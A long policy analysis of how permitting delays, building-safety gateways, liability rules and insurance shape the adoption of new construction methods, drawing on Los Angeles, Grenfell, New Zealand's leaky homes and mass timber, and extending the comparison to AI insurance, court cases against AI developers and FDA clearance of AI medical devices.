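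These estimates compare different projects, so they don't show what would happen if the city dropped a review. A project that goes to the Commission may be contentious in ways that height and floor area don't capture. The estimates also leave a lot unexplained, so two projects that look alike on paper could easily get their permits a year apart, and the developer has to pay for the land without knowing how long the permit will take.

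Gabriel and Kung then simulated a city that approved everything 25% faster. With the same projects and the same start dates, 11.9% more homes would have been finished by November 2022. This is the simplest form of slowing, in which the same buildings are finished later. They also compared the city's 15 council districts over time and found that developers started fewer projects where recent approvals had been slow or erratic. Adding this effect raises the gain to 33%. I would put much less weight on the 33% figure. Politicians who dislike development may slow approvals in their district and also put developers off in other ways, and the study's controls for council members and their campaign donors can only partly account for that. The data also omit projects whose permits had expired, so many developers who gave up are missing.

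A new underground power connection was also associated with 69 more days before the permit and 176 more during construction. In total across the homes affected, waiting for electricity added almost as much time as the need for planning permission.

### What developers pay to skip the wait

A landowner in Los Angeles County can get a set of plans fully approved and then sell the lot with the permits ready to issue. The buyer can start building at once, but only the approved design. In *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, Soltas and Gruber (2026) used this market to estimate the cost of permitting.

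Soltas and Gruber looked at lots that came up for sale more than once between 1995 and 2024, and compared the price changes of those that gained a permit with those that stayed unapproved. Simply comparing lots with and without permits would mislead, because owners may choose to get permits for their best lots, or for awkward ones that would otherwise scare buyers off. They used a language model to sort the listings by permit status from the agents' descriptions, and human reviewers agreed with 92% of its "fully approved" labels. Approval raised the price of vacant land by 50%, or about $48 per square foot. Prices showed no clear trend until about two years before approval, when listings started to mention pending permits and prices began to rise. If the neighbourhood had gradually become fashionable, prices would have climbed more smoothly.

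The 50% premium pays for more than time. The buyer also gets architects' and engineers' drawings, which would cost roughly 13% of the raw land's value, though any builder would need some of them anyway. Approval also settles doubts about the site. The premium was higher where the risk of lead pollution was higher, and Soltas and Gruber calculate that resolving such doubts could account for up to 40% of the premium.

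To separate the cost of waiting from the cost of effort, the study estimated what a developer would pay just to have the building sooner. A developer who needs a 10% annual return and expects a three-year wait should pay about a third more to avoid it, since 1.1 cubed is about 1.33. The study's own calculation, based on how much sooner approved projects were finished, gives a premium of 27% or 45% at that rate of return, depending on which other differences between projects are accounted for. At 27%, about half the cost of permitting is waiting and half is the work and expense of getting through the process. At 45%, nearly all of it is waiting.

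The evidence on completion is weaker, because few lots are built on twice and the study could only compare similar projects. About 35% of projects on unapproved land were finished within four years of the sale, and existing permits raised that share by 8 to 12 percentage points. Fast builders may prefer approved land, which would exaggerate the gain. Buying approved land also doesn't shorten the total time, because the previous owner has already waited for the permit.

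Permitting accounts for a third of the gap between what a finished home sells for and what it costs to build, according to Soltas and Gruber. In a competitive market, that gap equals the price of approved land. If land with a permit costs 1.5 times as much as land without one, the permit accounts for 0.5 out of 1.5, or a third, of that price. Soltas and Gruber count planning hearings and environmental review as permitting, along with the building code. A new wall panel would face only part of that process, and the delays that Gabriel and Kung tie to particular reviews come mostly from planning.

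An older, much-quoted estimate has the same problem. In 2000, Michael Luger and Kenneth Temkin used the development costs of new housing subdivisions in New Jersey to estimate that excessive regulation added $10,000 to $20,000 to each new home, or nearly double that in today's money. According to May, the figure combines delay with extra construction expense, impact fees and financing costs, so it doesn't isolate the cost of delay. It also depends on a judgment about which regulation is excessive.

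Luger and Temkin's surveys are more informative about causes. More than half of the New Jersey regulators they questioned blamed organised opposition from residents for delays to subdivisions, but only 9% of the state's developers did. Regulators also blamed mistakes by developers and contractors, and staff shortages in their own offices.

### How queues grow

A small staff shortage can cause disproportionately long delays. Suppose an office has one review desk that can handle 100 applications a month. Applications arrive at random and vary in how long they take, so when several arrive together, the later ones wait. The standard formula for such a queue gives the average time from arrival to decision, in months, as 1/(capacity − arrivals).

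To derive the formula, let *r* be arrivals divided by capacity, which is the share of the time the desk is busy. The average number of applications in the office is then *r*/(1 − *r*). At 95 arrivals a month, that is 0.95/0.05, or 19 applications. The average stay is this number divided by monthly arrivals, so it is 19/95 of a month, or six days.

| Applications a month | Desk busy | Average number in the office | Average time to a decision |
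|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% of the time | 4 | 1.5 days |
| 95 | 95% | 19 | 6 days |
| 99 | 99% | 99 | 30 days |
| 120 | Always | Grows by 20 a month | Grows without limit |

The review itself takes about seven hours in every row, so the difference between a day and a half at 80 applications a month and a month at 99 is time spent in the queue. A small increase in staff can therefore shorten the wait a lot. With 99 applications a month, raising capacity from 100 to 105 cuts the average time from 30 days to five.

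Backlogs also outlast whatever caused them. If an office that can process 100 applications a month receives 120 a month for half a year, it builds up a backlog of 120. If arrivals then fall to 95, the office can clear only five old cases a month, so the backlog takes two years to clear. Real offices have several reviewers, send drawings back for correction and give urgent cases priority, so the numbers differ, but waits still climb steeply as an office nears capacity. The same would be true of an office that had to test AI models before release.

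An overloaded office can also keep its queue short by checking less.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The foam insulation behind the panels was also combustible.

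The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found failures at every check that should have kept these products off the building. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to the wall it submitted for a fire test and did not mention them in its marketing. Arconic, which made the panels, withheld poor test results from the body that certified the panels. That body's certificates do much the same job as American evaluation reports. Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, relied for years on a test of an earlier version of its product. Retesting is meant to prevent this, as with 3D-printed walls.

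The last check was building control, the British term for plan review and inspection. The local council's surveyor passed the work without properly checking the walls. He told the inquiry he had been handling as many as 130 jobs at a time. Elsewhere, developers could hire a private inspector instead of using the council. According to *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026), Hansard's record of a House of Lords debate, the inquiry found that letting the industry choose its regulator had created a commercial incentive not to regulate too strongly.

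### The ban on combustible walls

In December 2018, long before the inquiry reported, the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats, student housing, care homes and hospitals in England with a floor 18 metres or more above the ground. Previously, a developer could use them if the complete wall passed a large-scale fire test. The ban replaced this performance-based rule with a prescriptive one that set a fixed standard for the materials themselves, the opposite of the change reformers recommend for the United States.

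The ban targeted plastic-cored panels and foam, but it also applies to timber because it covers the whole thickness of the wall, including any structure inside. A cross-laminated timber panel in an outer wall breaks the rule even behind layers of plasterboard. The nine-storey London block of 2008, an early showpiece for the material, had load-bearing timber in its outer walls, and nobody could build it that way now. The American code allows an 18-storey timber building as long as the timber is covered.

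Timber floors and inner walls remain legal, and the ban does not apply to offices. A developer can still build a tall block of flats partly in timber, with outer walls of steel or concrete, but then needs two structural systems and loses much of the speed that made timber panels attractive. The ban will probably steer timber away from tall housing and toward offices and low buildings, though within tall housing its effect is closer to a stop.

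Whether the ban was right depends on how far the tests can be trusted. Dame Judith Hackitt, the engineer who led the government's review of building regulations after the fire, did not recommend a ban in her May 2018 report. A covered timber wall that passes an honestly run fire test may well be safe enough, but the ban excludes it. However, a list of permitted materials is much harder to cheat than a test, and evidence that emerged later about insulation makers gave the ban a better justification than ministers had when they introduced it.

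### England's new gate

Hackitt recommended a new system for approving high-rise buildings, and Parliament created one in the Building Safety Act 2022. Since October 2023, a developer in England has needed approval from the Building Safety Regulator before starting a residential building of at least seven storeys or 18 metres, or major work on an existing building of that height. This stage is called gateway 2. A later stage, gateway 3, resembles an American certificate of occupancy.

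The regulator argues that the building regulations have not changed, only the way it assesses compliance. If so, the change is close to a natural experiment in adding an approval requirement while keeping the rules the same. Developers must now have a design approved before construction begins, whereas they used to settle or alter critical parts of it after work had started.

The law allows the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight on work to an existing one. By 2025 it was missing both deadlines by a wide margin. The Chartered Institute of Building's *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings* (2025) reports industry evidence of waits of more than 40 weeks, and the Lords committee heard from many applicants who had waited up to a year. In December 2025 an MP told the House of Commons that the regulator was rejecting around 70%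 of applications (Hansard, 2025).

Both the regulator and the applicants contributed to the delays. One of the regulator's witnesses told the UK Parliament that it had started from "literally a blank piece of paper". It assembled a team of borrowed specialists for each case, and inspectors and fire engineers were scarce across the country. Applicants complained that nobody had told them what a successful application looked like. But some developers could not show how their building would avoid collapse, and applicants' own computer models commonly showed smoke being pumped into the fire exits.

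The gate also covered a lot of minor work. Leaseholders needed the national regulator's approval for some renovations inside their own flats, and the same scarce experts handled these cases and new towers. Parliament had created the system because of Grenfell, but it also delayed repairs, including the removal of dangerous cladding, which kept people longer in buildings with a similar hazard.

### Reforms and the figures for 2026

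In August 2025 the regulator set up an Innovation Unit with specialists to assess new buildings. The regulator also received new leadership and more money, and in January 2026 it left the Health and Safety Executive to become a separate body. It now plans to let construction start before developers have completed the parts of the design that don't affect safety. The government is also consulting on lighter treatment for small works.

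According to Fire Safety Matters' *Gateway 2 approvals continue to rise reports BSR* (2026), the median approval time fell from 43 weeks in August 2025 to 22 weeks a year later, while the unit's approval rate rose from 39% to 91%. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows that the regulator approved 370 of 403 applications in all categories, or 92%, in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. The median approval time was 20 weeks for new buildings, 30 for internal refurbishment and 32 for repairs to existing buildings. All three medians are still well over the legal limits.

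The approval rate overstates how often applications succeed because it leaves out those that the regulator refuses to consider or that applicants withdraw. The trade body FIS (2026) counted 340 decisions between 11 May and 1 August, 82% of them approvals, and another 300 applications that were invalid or withdrawn. Only about 44% of the 640 applications therefore ended in approval. Many applicants will have corrected and resubmitted their applications, but the official figures count their wait only from the resubmission.

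The median for new buildings also leaves out complex cases. In the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data April to June 2026* (2026), it was 22 weeks, while complex cases, which the regulator tracked separately, had a median of 32 weeks. The 22-week figure helps show how long an ordinary project takes, but it is a poor guide for anyone proposing an unusual building.

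A queue can persist even when an office is keeping up with new applications. Over those 12 weeks the regulator received 705 applications and closed 729. With 1,505 in progress and about 60 closed a week, the average stay works out to about 25 weeks. The regulator did a similar calculation for refurbishments, multiplying 43 new applications a week by a 28-week wait to get an expected caseload of about 1,200. The actual caseload was 952, which suggests that newer cases were moving faster.

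Staff numbers explain part of the improvement. The number of people working on applications rose from 296 in the first full week of April to 377 in early June, then fell to 335 by the end of the month. About two-thirds of them came from outside organisations, so the regulator's capacity depends partly on how many people other employers can spare. Better applications also helped. The regulator estimates that well-prepared applications go through about 50% faster, and it has published more guidance on what it expects.

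Developers then hurried to apply before a new tax on housing developments, the Building Safety Levy, took effect on 1 October 2026. The regulator received 17 applications for higher-risk buildings in July, 34 in August, 64 in September and six in October. By 1 November it had 183 applications for new buildings and conversions in progress, up from 138 in June. It had decided only 42 in the previous 12 weeks, and at that rate it would take about a year to clear the queue, unless it rejects many applications as invalid. The 20-week median covers only projects that have finished the process, so those submitted in September may wait longer.

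The amount of housing that gateway 2 has delayed is harder to estimate, because interest rates rose before it opened and many schemes had to be redesigned after the government decided to require second staircases in new blocks of flats over 18 metres. The regulator counts 24,689 homes under construction after passing gateway 2, and another 24,833 that have approval but have not started. Something other than gateway 2 is now holding up about half of the approved homes, although some developers may have received their approval only recently.

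Comparing blocks just above the 18-metre line with blocks just below it would help, but the gate may lead some developers to design lower buildings to stay under the line. The safety benefit is also still unknown. No new building that went through gateway 2 had reached gateway 3 by November 2026, so the only evidence is the faults that reviewers caught in the plans.

### Software that checks plans

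Cities have long promised that software would speed up permits. May reports claims by an alliance promoting electronic permitting that Los Angeles had cut waiting times for permits, plan checks and inspection bookings almost tenfold by 2003, and that Fairfax County, Virginia, had cut processing from more than four hours to less than one. May calls the evidence anecdotal. Even if the claims are true, the average apartment project in Los Angeles still took 652 days to approve in the following decade. The software probably sped up service at the permit counter, but large projects spent most of their approval time at other stages.

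Newer tools read the drawings and compare them with the rules. After the fires of January 2025, Los Angeles adopted one, made by the Australian company Archistar, that lets applicants check a design before they submit it. City staff still make the decision. Most published figures for time saved come from vendors or the officials who bought the software, so they are weak evidence until a city auditor compares similar projects from before and after the city adopted the software.

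One project that Gabriel and Kung describe, a block of 51 low-cost flats in South Los Angeles, spent 119 days with the planners, 323 days with the building department and 1,260 days under construction. A perfect plan-checking tool could remove at most the 323 days, about a fifth of the total, because it could not shorten planning hearings or construction. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because the architect probably spent some of those days correcting drawings.

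England might gain more, because so many applications there fail over missing or contradictory documents. Software that caught these problems before submission would reduce reviewers' work, which shortens everyone's wait when the office is near capacity. But if the software also makes applications easier to prepare, more people will apply, and the office could be overloaded again.

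## Liability and insurance as brakes on new methods

A permit doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit. If the imaginary panel in Raleigh passes every inspection and falls apart five years later, the building's owner can still sue the people who chose it, made it and installed it. They and their insurers know this in advance, so even when a method is legal and quick to approve, there may be no engineer willing to sign the drawings.

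### Who pays when a building fails

The owner usually has contracts with the designer and the main builder, and can sue the designer for a careless design or the builder for bad work. The builder can pass the claim on to a subcontractor. The manufacturer may be liable for a defective product, although many American states limit these claims when the owner has no contract with it and the loss is purely financial. Someone who buys the building later has to prove negligence, or rely on a warranty that courts in most states read into the sale of a new home. Most states cut off claims a fixed number of years after completion, often around ten.

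Lawsuits against American cities over bad inspections rarely succeed. Most states shield local governments from such claims, on the reasoning that inspectors owe a duty to the public as a whole and not to individual owners. New Zealand's courts decided that inspectors do owe a duty to individual owners, and the results were expensive.

The law holds engineers and architects to a standard of care, which is the skill and care that competent members of their profession would ordinarily use in similar circumstances. They aren't required to produce a perfect building. At a trial, expert witnesses describe what other engineers do. For a concrete floor, they can point to thousands of examples and a section of the code. There is no common practice yet for a new type of panel, so if the panel fails, the engineer has to defend a personal judgment. Professional indemnity insurance normally covers only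 failures to meet the ordinary standard, and not an engineer's guarantee to a developer that the panel will work.

The engineer also gains little by specifying the panel. If it saves $300,000, the developer keeps the money, while the engineer earns about the same fee, does more analysis and takes on a risk that concrete would avoid. It therefore makes sense for the engineer to specify concrete even if the panel is better on average.

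For years, European engineers who used cross-laminated timber (CLT) relied more on professional judgment and on guidance from elsewhere, because the first version of Eurocode 5, the European standard for timber structures, had no rules for CLT, according to *Mass timber’s next challenge is engineering confidence*, an article from Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers. The second version covers it. Luke Bisby, a fire engineer at the University of Edinburgh, says in the article that a large timber building is possible but demands much more care and understanding from its designers and from the officials who approve it.

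Common practice is not a complete defence. In 2014 a cigarette on a balcony set fire to the Lacrosse apartment tower in Melbourne, and the flames climbed its plastic-cored aluminium panels. The surveyor who had approved the panels argued that other surveyors accepted them too. In 2019 a tribunal rejected this argument, finding that shared reading of the code unreasonable. It assigned 39% of the responsibility to the fire engineer, 33% to the surveyor and 25% to the architect. So a familiar method is legally safer mostly because it has a record, and a bad method can still leave its users liable even if everyone uses it.

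### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand adopted a performance-based code under its Building Act of 1991. The code required walls to keep out water that could damage the building, and designers could either follow an officially accepted method or show that another one worked. The act also let owners hire a private certifier to check the work instead of the local council.

At about the same time, buyers began to favour Mediterranean-style houses, with smooth plaster walls, balconies and little or no roof overhang. Builders often made the walls from sheets or foam panels fixed directly to the frame and sealed with a coating. A 1995 change to the timber standard then allowed untreated pine framing, which decays quickly once wet. Water got in at the joints and around the windows, and it could not drain out because there was no gap behind the cladding.

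In February 2002 the Building Industry Authority, which ran the code, appointed three people to investigate. Their *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) described frames that had largely rotted within two years of construction. Its best figures came from a surveying firm's inspections of 287 homes, about 60% of which let in an unacceptable amount of water. Buyers had ordered the inspections, so the homes were not a random sample.

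The inquiry blamed several failures rather than one product. Designers left out flashings, the strips that direct water away from joints, and the official guidance gave less detail on keeping out water than on structural strength. Developers had also split the work among so many subcontractors, sometimes more than 50 on a large site, that nobody took overall responsibility. Companies that built large numbers of houses to proven designs generally avoided the problem. Officials had too readily accepted that new combinations of materials met the performance-based code.

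The inquiry recommended more prescriptive guidance, a proper procedure for approving alternative methods, and removing sealed cladding from the accepted methods in high-risk areas. New Zealand kept its performance-based code but followed much of this advice. From 2004 its standard solution for wall framing again called for treated timber, and riskier designs needed a drained gap behind the cladding. Plaster houses that looked sealed remained legal in a different form. The private certifiers disappeared because insurers stopped covering them for leaks, and they could not keep their approval without insurance.

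### Councils as the last payers

Hunn and his colleagues guessed that repairs to a decade's worth of apartments with this kind of cladding might cost NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million. In 2009 the accountants PwC estimated that the country had about 42,000 leaky homes of all kinds, at a total cost of about NZ$11.3 billion. The two figures cover different sets of buildings, but the gap still shows how little anyone knew about the scale of the problem in 2002. According to Building Today's *Weathertightness*, an expert panel thought PwC's estimate seriously understated the problem, while the government considered the method sound and the numbers uncertain.

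Many developers had set up a company for each project and wound it up afterwards, and many small builders had gone out of business, but councils could not shut down. New Zealand's courts had held since the 1970s that a council owes homeowners a duty of care when it checks a building, and the Privy Council in London, then the country's highest court, confirmed this in 1996. Under joint and several liability, an owner could recover the whole loss from any one party at fault, so owners pursued the council even if its share of the blame was small.

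Hunn and colleagues found that most owners settled out of court, often under confidentiality agreements that denied other builders the information they needed to avoid the same mistakes.

Councils became more cautious. In the explanatory note to its *Building Amendment Bill*, the New Zealand Government blames the liability rule for risk-averse behaviour that has raised costs and delayed building. The government has reason to make this case for its own reform, but the Commerce Commission, the country's competition regulator, reached a similar view in December 2022. It found that the regulatory system gives designers, builders and councils reasons to favour familiar products over new or competing ones. One company supplied about 94% of New Zealand's plasterboard. When its stock ran short that year, the government issued guidance to help builders and councils accept substitutes.

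Liability is unlikely to be the only cause of caution about new methods. The law mostly protects American cities from lawsuits, but their officials are cautious too, because they risk their careers if there is a safety lapse.

### How a NZ$100,000 loss is split

The bill would replace joint and several liability with proportionate liability, under which each party pays only for its own share of the fault. In its example, a defect in a new roof causes a NZ$100,000 loss, and a court finds the head contractor 70% responsible, the roofing subcontractor 20% and the council 10%.

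If all three can pay, both rules produce the same result. Under joint and several liability the owner might collect the full sum from the council, but the council could then recover NZ$70,000 from the contractor and NZ$20,000 from the roofer. The results differ only when at least one of them cannot pay. The table assumes that the remaining parties divide the unpaid share in proportion to their own fault, which is two to one for the roofer and the council.

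| Who can still pay | Joint and several: owner recovers | Joint and several: council pays | Proportionate: owner recovers | Proportionate: council pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | NZ$100,000 | NZ$10,000 | NZ$100,000 | NZ$10,000 |
| Roofer and council | NZ$100,000 | NZ$33,333 | NZ$30,000 | NZ$10,000 |
| Council only | NZ$100,000 | NZ$100,000 | NZ$10,000 | NZ$10,000 |

In the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026), building minister Chris Penk said that councils had been paying for defects they did not cause. More exactly, they had been paying other people's shares of the liability for defects they had contributed to, since a council that did its job properly owes nothing under either rule.

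The reform could make a council much less cautious. Suppose an official thinks an unfamiliar cladding has a 1% chance of causing this loss, and expects the builders to be gone by then. Accepting the cladding would cost the council an average of NZ$1,000 a house under the old rule and NZ$100 under the new one. The reform would therefore cut by 90% both the council's financial reason to refuse a good product and its financial reason to check a bad one.

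### A reform waiting for a government

Under the new rule, the owner bears any share of the loss that a liable party can't pay, so the bill adds protections for owners. Most new homes and renovations worth NZ$100,000 or more would need a warranty lasting at least one year for ordinary defects and ten for structural ones, and designers would need indemnity insurance. Whether the warranty covers a wall that leaks in the fourth year may depend on how the regulations define a structural defect. *Proportionate liability*, a commentary by Gould from the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts, points out that the warranty requirement excludes large apartment complexes, which matters because leaks were common in apartments.

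A warranty also depends on the provider surviving a wave of claims. Hunn and colleagues reported that in Vancouver, where more than half of some 800 apartment complexes built between 1980 and 1995 leaked, the builders' warranty scheme had collapsed. Under the New Zealand bill, the government could suspend the warranty and insurance requirements for up to two years at a time if cover became scarce or too expensive. Councils would keep their reduced liability during the suspension, so a homeowner whose builder went bankrupt could have nobody to pay most of the loss.

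Parliament gave the bill its first reading on 2 July 2026 and sent it to a committee, which took submissions until 15 November, according to *The Building Amendment Bill needs you!* (2026), a notice from the building supplier Carters. New Zealand held a general election on 7 November, before submissions closed. The coalition that had introduced the bill fell short of a majority in the final count on 27 November and needed the support of the small Opportunity Party, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a government was unlikely to form before the new year. The new Parliament has to decide which unfinished bills to continue. Even if the bill becomes law, proportionate liability would apply only to consents issued at least a year later. The old rule will therefore govern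 every building approved before about 2028, and owners can bring claims for up to ten years.

### Synthetic stucco in North Carolina

North Carolina had already experienced a smaller version of the same failure with synthetic stucco, a foam-insulated cladding that worked well on commercial buildings but let water into houses. Homeowners around the coastal city of Wilmington began to find rot in the mid-1990s. Their class action against several manufacturers, *Ruff v. Parex*, led to settlements, and Dryvit, a leading manufacturer, reached a national settlement in the early 2000s.

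North Carolina changed its rules long before the litigation ended. In March 1996, according to Hunn and colleagues, its Building Code Council adopted guidelines that effectively ended the use of the sealed version, and from 1997 any synthetic stucco on a wood-framed house needed an internal drainage layer. Georgia passed similar rules in 1997, and the manufacturer USG said it would stop selling the sealed version and concentrate on the drained one. The national model codes later required drainage on wood-framed houses too, so the state and national rules changed the product's design without banning it.

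The organisation that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, now part of Verisk, published an optional clause that excludes synthetic stucco from a contractor's general liability policy. The clause can apply to the drained version as well as the sealed one, so the exclusion can remain after the defect that led to it has been fixed. A contractor whose policy contains the clause can legally install the safer drained wall but has no cover if something goes wrong, and many general contractors and lenders insist on cover.

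### Timber buildings before they are finished

A mass timber building is most vulnerable during construction, when the sprinklers aren't running and much of the protective board isn't up. Builder's risk insurance covers damage in this period, and lenders usually require it. Brokers commonly report that this insurance costs several times as much for mass timber as for concrete or steel, partly because some insurers treat heavy panels like ordinary light wood framing, which burns much faster. Insurers price each project privately, so there are no good public figures. They may also ask for night guards, limits on welding and a plan for keeping the panels dry.

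The premium alone seldom decides whether a developer builds with timber. Suppose insurance for a $50 million concrete building costs 0.1% of its value a year, and insurance for a timber one costs five times as much. The difference is $200,000 a year, which faster construction could recover. A bigger problem is that one insurer may cover only part of the building's value. The broker then has to find several insurers, and if together they can't cover the full value, the lender will not release the money.

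Insurers' caution is reasonable given how little experience they have. The number of claims in a period varies by roughly its square root, so an estimate based on *n* claims has a relative error of about 1/√*n*. To be 90% sure of being within 5% of the true rate, an insurer needs 1.645/√*n* to equal 0.05, or about 1,080 claims. If one timber project in 200 had a serious fire, the roughly 2,500 American projects would have produced about 12 claims, even if all of them had been built. At the same 90% confidence, the estimate could be off by nearly 50% either way, before allowing for differences between the buildings.

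Fire tests can't fill this gap, because the test fires behind the code changes were set in finished rooms, and insurers also worry about water damage and repair costs. Seattle DJC's *Making the case for mass timber in tall buildings* reports that a team led by the construction company Skanska won a federal grant to address what insurers don't know about mid-rise and high-rise timber construction. Public funding makes sense because a contractor that collected the data alone would pay for something that also benefits its competitors.

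### Warranties for British modular homes

In Britain, private warranties on new homes work much like an approval gate. Mortgage lenders normally want a new home to have a ten-year warranty against structural defects, and one provider, the National House Building Council, covers most new homes. The law doesn't require builders to meet the Council's requirements, but a home without a warranty is hard to sell to anyone who needs a mortgage.

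A modular manufacturer therefore has to persuade the warranty provider as well as the building inspector. In 2013 the industry set up the Buildoffsite Property Assurance Scheme, whose assessors check a factory's system and judge whether its homes should last at least 60 years, long enough for two full mortgages. The National House Building Council runs its own assessment of new systems. Both work like an American evaluation report. The manufacturer has to pay for the assessment before it has much revenue, which favours large firms. It is unknown how many homes the need for assessment has kept from being built, and the failed British factories had other troubles.

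### Insurers' first moves on AI

Some insurers have begun writing exclusions for AI, as they did for synthetic stucco. Verisk published optional clauses, available from January 2026, that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies that applies to almost any use or development of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG and Great American had also asked American regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to apply its own at that point. The filings don't show how many policies now contain such clauses.

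Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies pay if a system performs much worse than when it was first assessed, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a standard that a company's AI agents must meet and repeated tests of whether they do.

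AI developers' insurance cover is small next to the possible claims. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though people familiar with the policy disagreed over the amount. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit by authors.

### What courts have decided about AI developers

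Few courts have ruled on whether an AI developer must pay for harm its system causes, and the early decisions differ. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's claims to go ahead against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used heavily before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for the design claims, so product liability law could apply. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

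In the same month, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host, over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had made up about him. The court found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings. It also found no negligence, partly because OpenAI had done more than others in the industry to reduce errors and Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently. At this early stage of a professional standard of care, when an industry has few settled practices, a leading company can do a lot to set the standard by which courts judge it.

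In August 2025 a Florida jury was tougher on Tesla, finding it 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver, who was found 67% responsible, was using its Autopilot system. Florida uses proportionate liability, so Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation. It also owed $200 million in punitive damages. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla. The allocation rule will matter just as much when a developer, a company that adapted the model and a careless user all contribute to a loss.

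A revised EU directive makes producers liable for defective products, explicitly including software, without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

One advantage of liability over advance approval is that it reacts to what goes wrong. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, which compares American and European rules, the law professor Kaminski argues that the kind of regulation now common for AI lacks this feedback and usually does not compensate the people it fails to protect. It also tends to assume that society will adopt the technology and that the task is to fix the technology's flaws. The leaky buildings suggest that liability gives poor feedback when harm takes years to appear, the parties settle in secret, or the firm that caused the harm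 has closed.

### Too little loss data

Insurers influenced buildings because they knew, from records of many fires, how often each type of building burned and what it cost. They could therefore offer discounts for a brick wall or a sprinkler that were accurate on average. Since 1995, Verisk and its predecessor have also graded American communities on how well they enforce their building codes, and insurers can use the grades to set premiums.

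Insurers don't yet have comparable loss records for AI. Public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but insurers also need to know what each incident cost and how many uses ended without one. Past losses are also a poor guide when a developer replaces its model every few months, just as tests of one 3D printer and concrete mix reveal little about another. House fires mostly happen one at a time, but a flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of companies in the same week. Leaky cladding posed a similar risk, and insurers mostly responded by withdrawing.

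Insurers that lack data on a new technology can test it instead of refusing to cover it. When electric lighting was new, American fire insurers paid for the testing that grew into UL, the company that now evaluates 3D-printed walls. The new AI insurers are trying something similar by testing systems before covering them. If developers come to value cover enough to change what they build, these tests could steer them towards designs that insurers can check.

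Whether insurance slows a new method depends on who requires it. A British house without a warranty loses most of its buyers, and an American building project without builder's risk cover may lose its loan. Most companies that use AI have no lender or law demanding AI insurance, so when an insurer excludes AI from a policy, they bear any losses themselves and rarely stop using the system. Corporate customers could change this by writing insurance requirements into their contracts with AI suppliers, as general contractors do with their subcontractors.

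## AI that already needs a permit: medical devices, robotaxis and data centres

In a few fields, a public official, unlike an insurer, can stop a company from using an AI system, because the law already required permission before AI arrived. Software that reads hospital scans needs clearance from a medical regulator, and a self-driving taxi needs a licence in some states. The data centres that run AI models need zoning approval, building permits and a power supply.

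### How AI medical devices get cleared

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software whose maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. An FDA notice lists three routes to market. In 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that the new device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. A De Novo request is for a device of low or moderate risk that has no such predecessor. If the request succeeds, it creates a category that makers of later devices can use for comparison. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, usually requires clinical trials.

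The 510(k) route resembles the alternative-methods approval of a new floor panel because both require proof of equivalence, but FDA clearance applies in every state. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers, and AI devices have typically taken about five months in total. A De Novo request often takes about a year.

The number of cleared AI devices has grown fast. *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, a summary of a study on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the FDA authorised fewer than two AI devices a year up to 2014 and 331 in 2025. By the end of 2025 it had authorised 1,430, of which 1,376 (96%) used the 510(k) route. The FDA's list had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The list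 can't show whether approvals slowed in 2026, because the agency adds devices in batches, and MedTech Dive, a trade publication that tracks the list, notes that it is not exhaustive.

Radiology accounts for 1,094 of the 1,430 devices, pathology for nine and psychiatry for none. The equivalence rule probably contributes, because a company with a new tool for reading chest scans has hundreds of predecessors to choose from, while the first company in an empty field has to make the whole case itself. But hospitals had stored scans digitally for years, with a radiologist's written report attached to each, so developers would have started with radiology under almost any rules.

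Generative AI is a clearer case of a poor fit for the procedure. The Medical Futurist found that, as of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or runs on a large language model. Reviewers can test a device against its stated purpose, but a language model will answer almost any question. The FDA does not publish pending or rejected applications, so outsiders can't tell how many companies have applied.

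### Approving updates in advance

Medical software, like the concrete mix used in 3D-printed buildings, keeps changing after approval. Makers ordinarily need a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which gives them a reason not to update a working product. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the agency published final guidance on these plans in December 2024.

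A plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks each could bring. For example, a company could plan to retrain its scan reader on images from a new brand of scanner and release the new version once it matches the old one's accuracy on a fixed set of cases. If the new version fails, or if the company wants the software to look for a different disease, the company has to apply again. Plans remove much of the delay for foreseeable improvements but help less when a company wants to replace the underlying model with a new kind, so they may steer makers towards gradual retraining.

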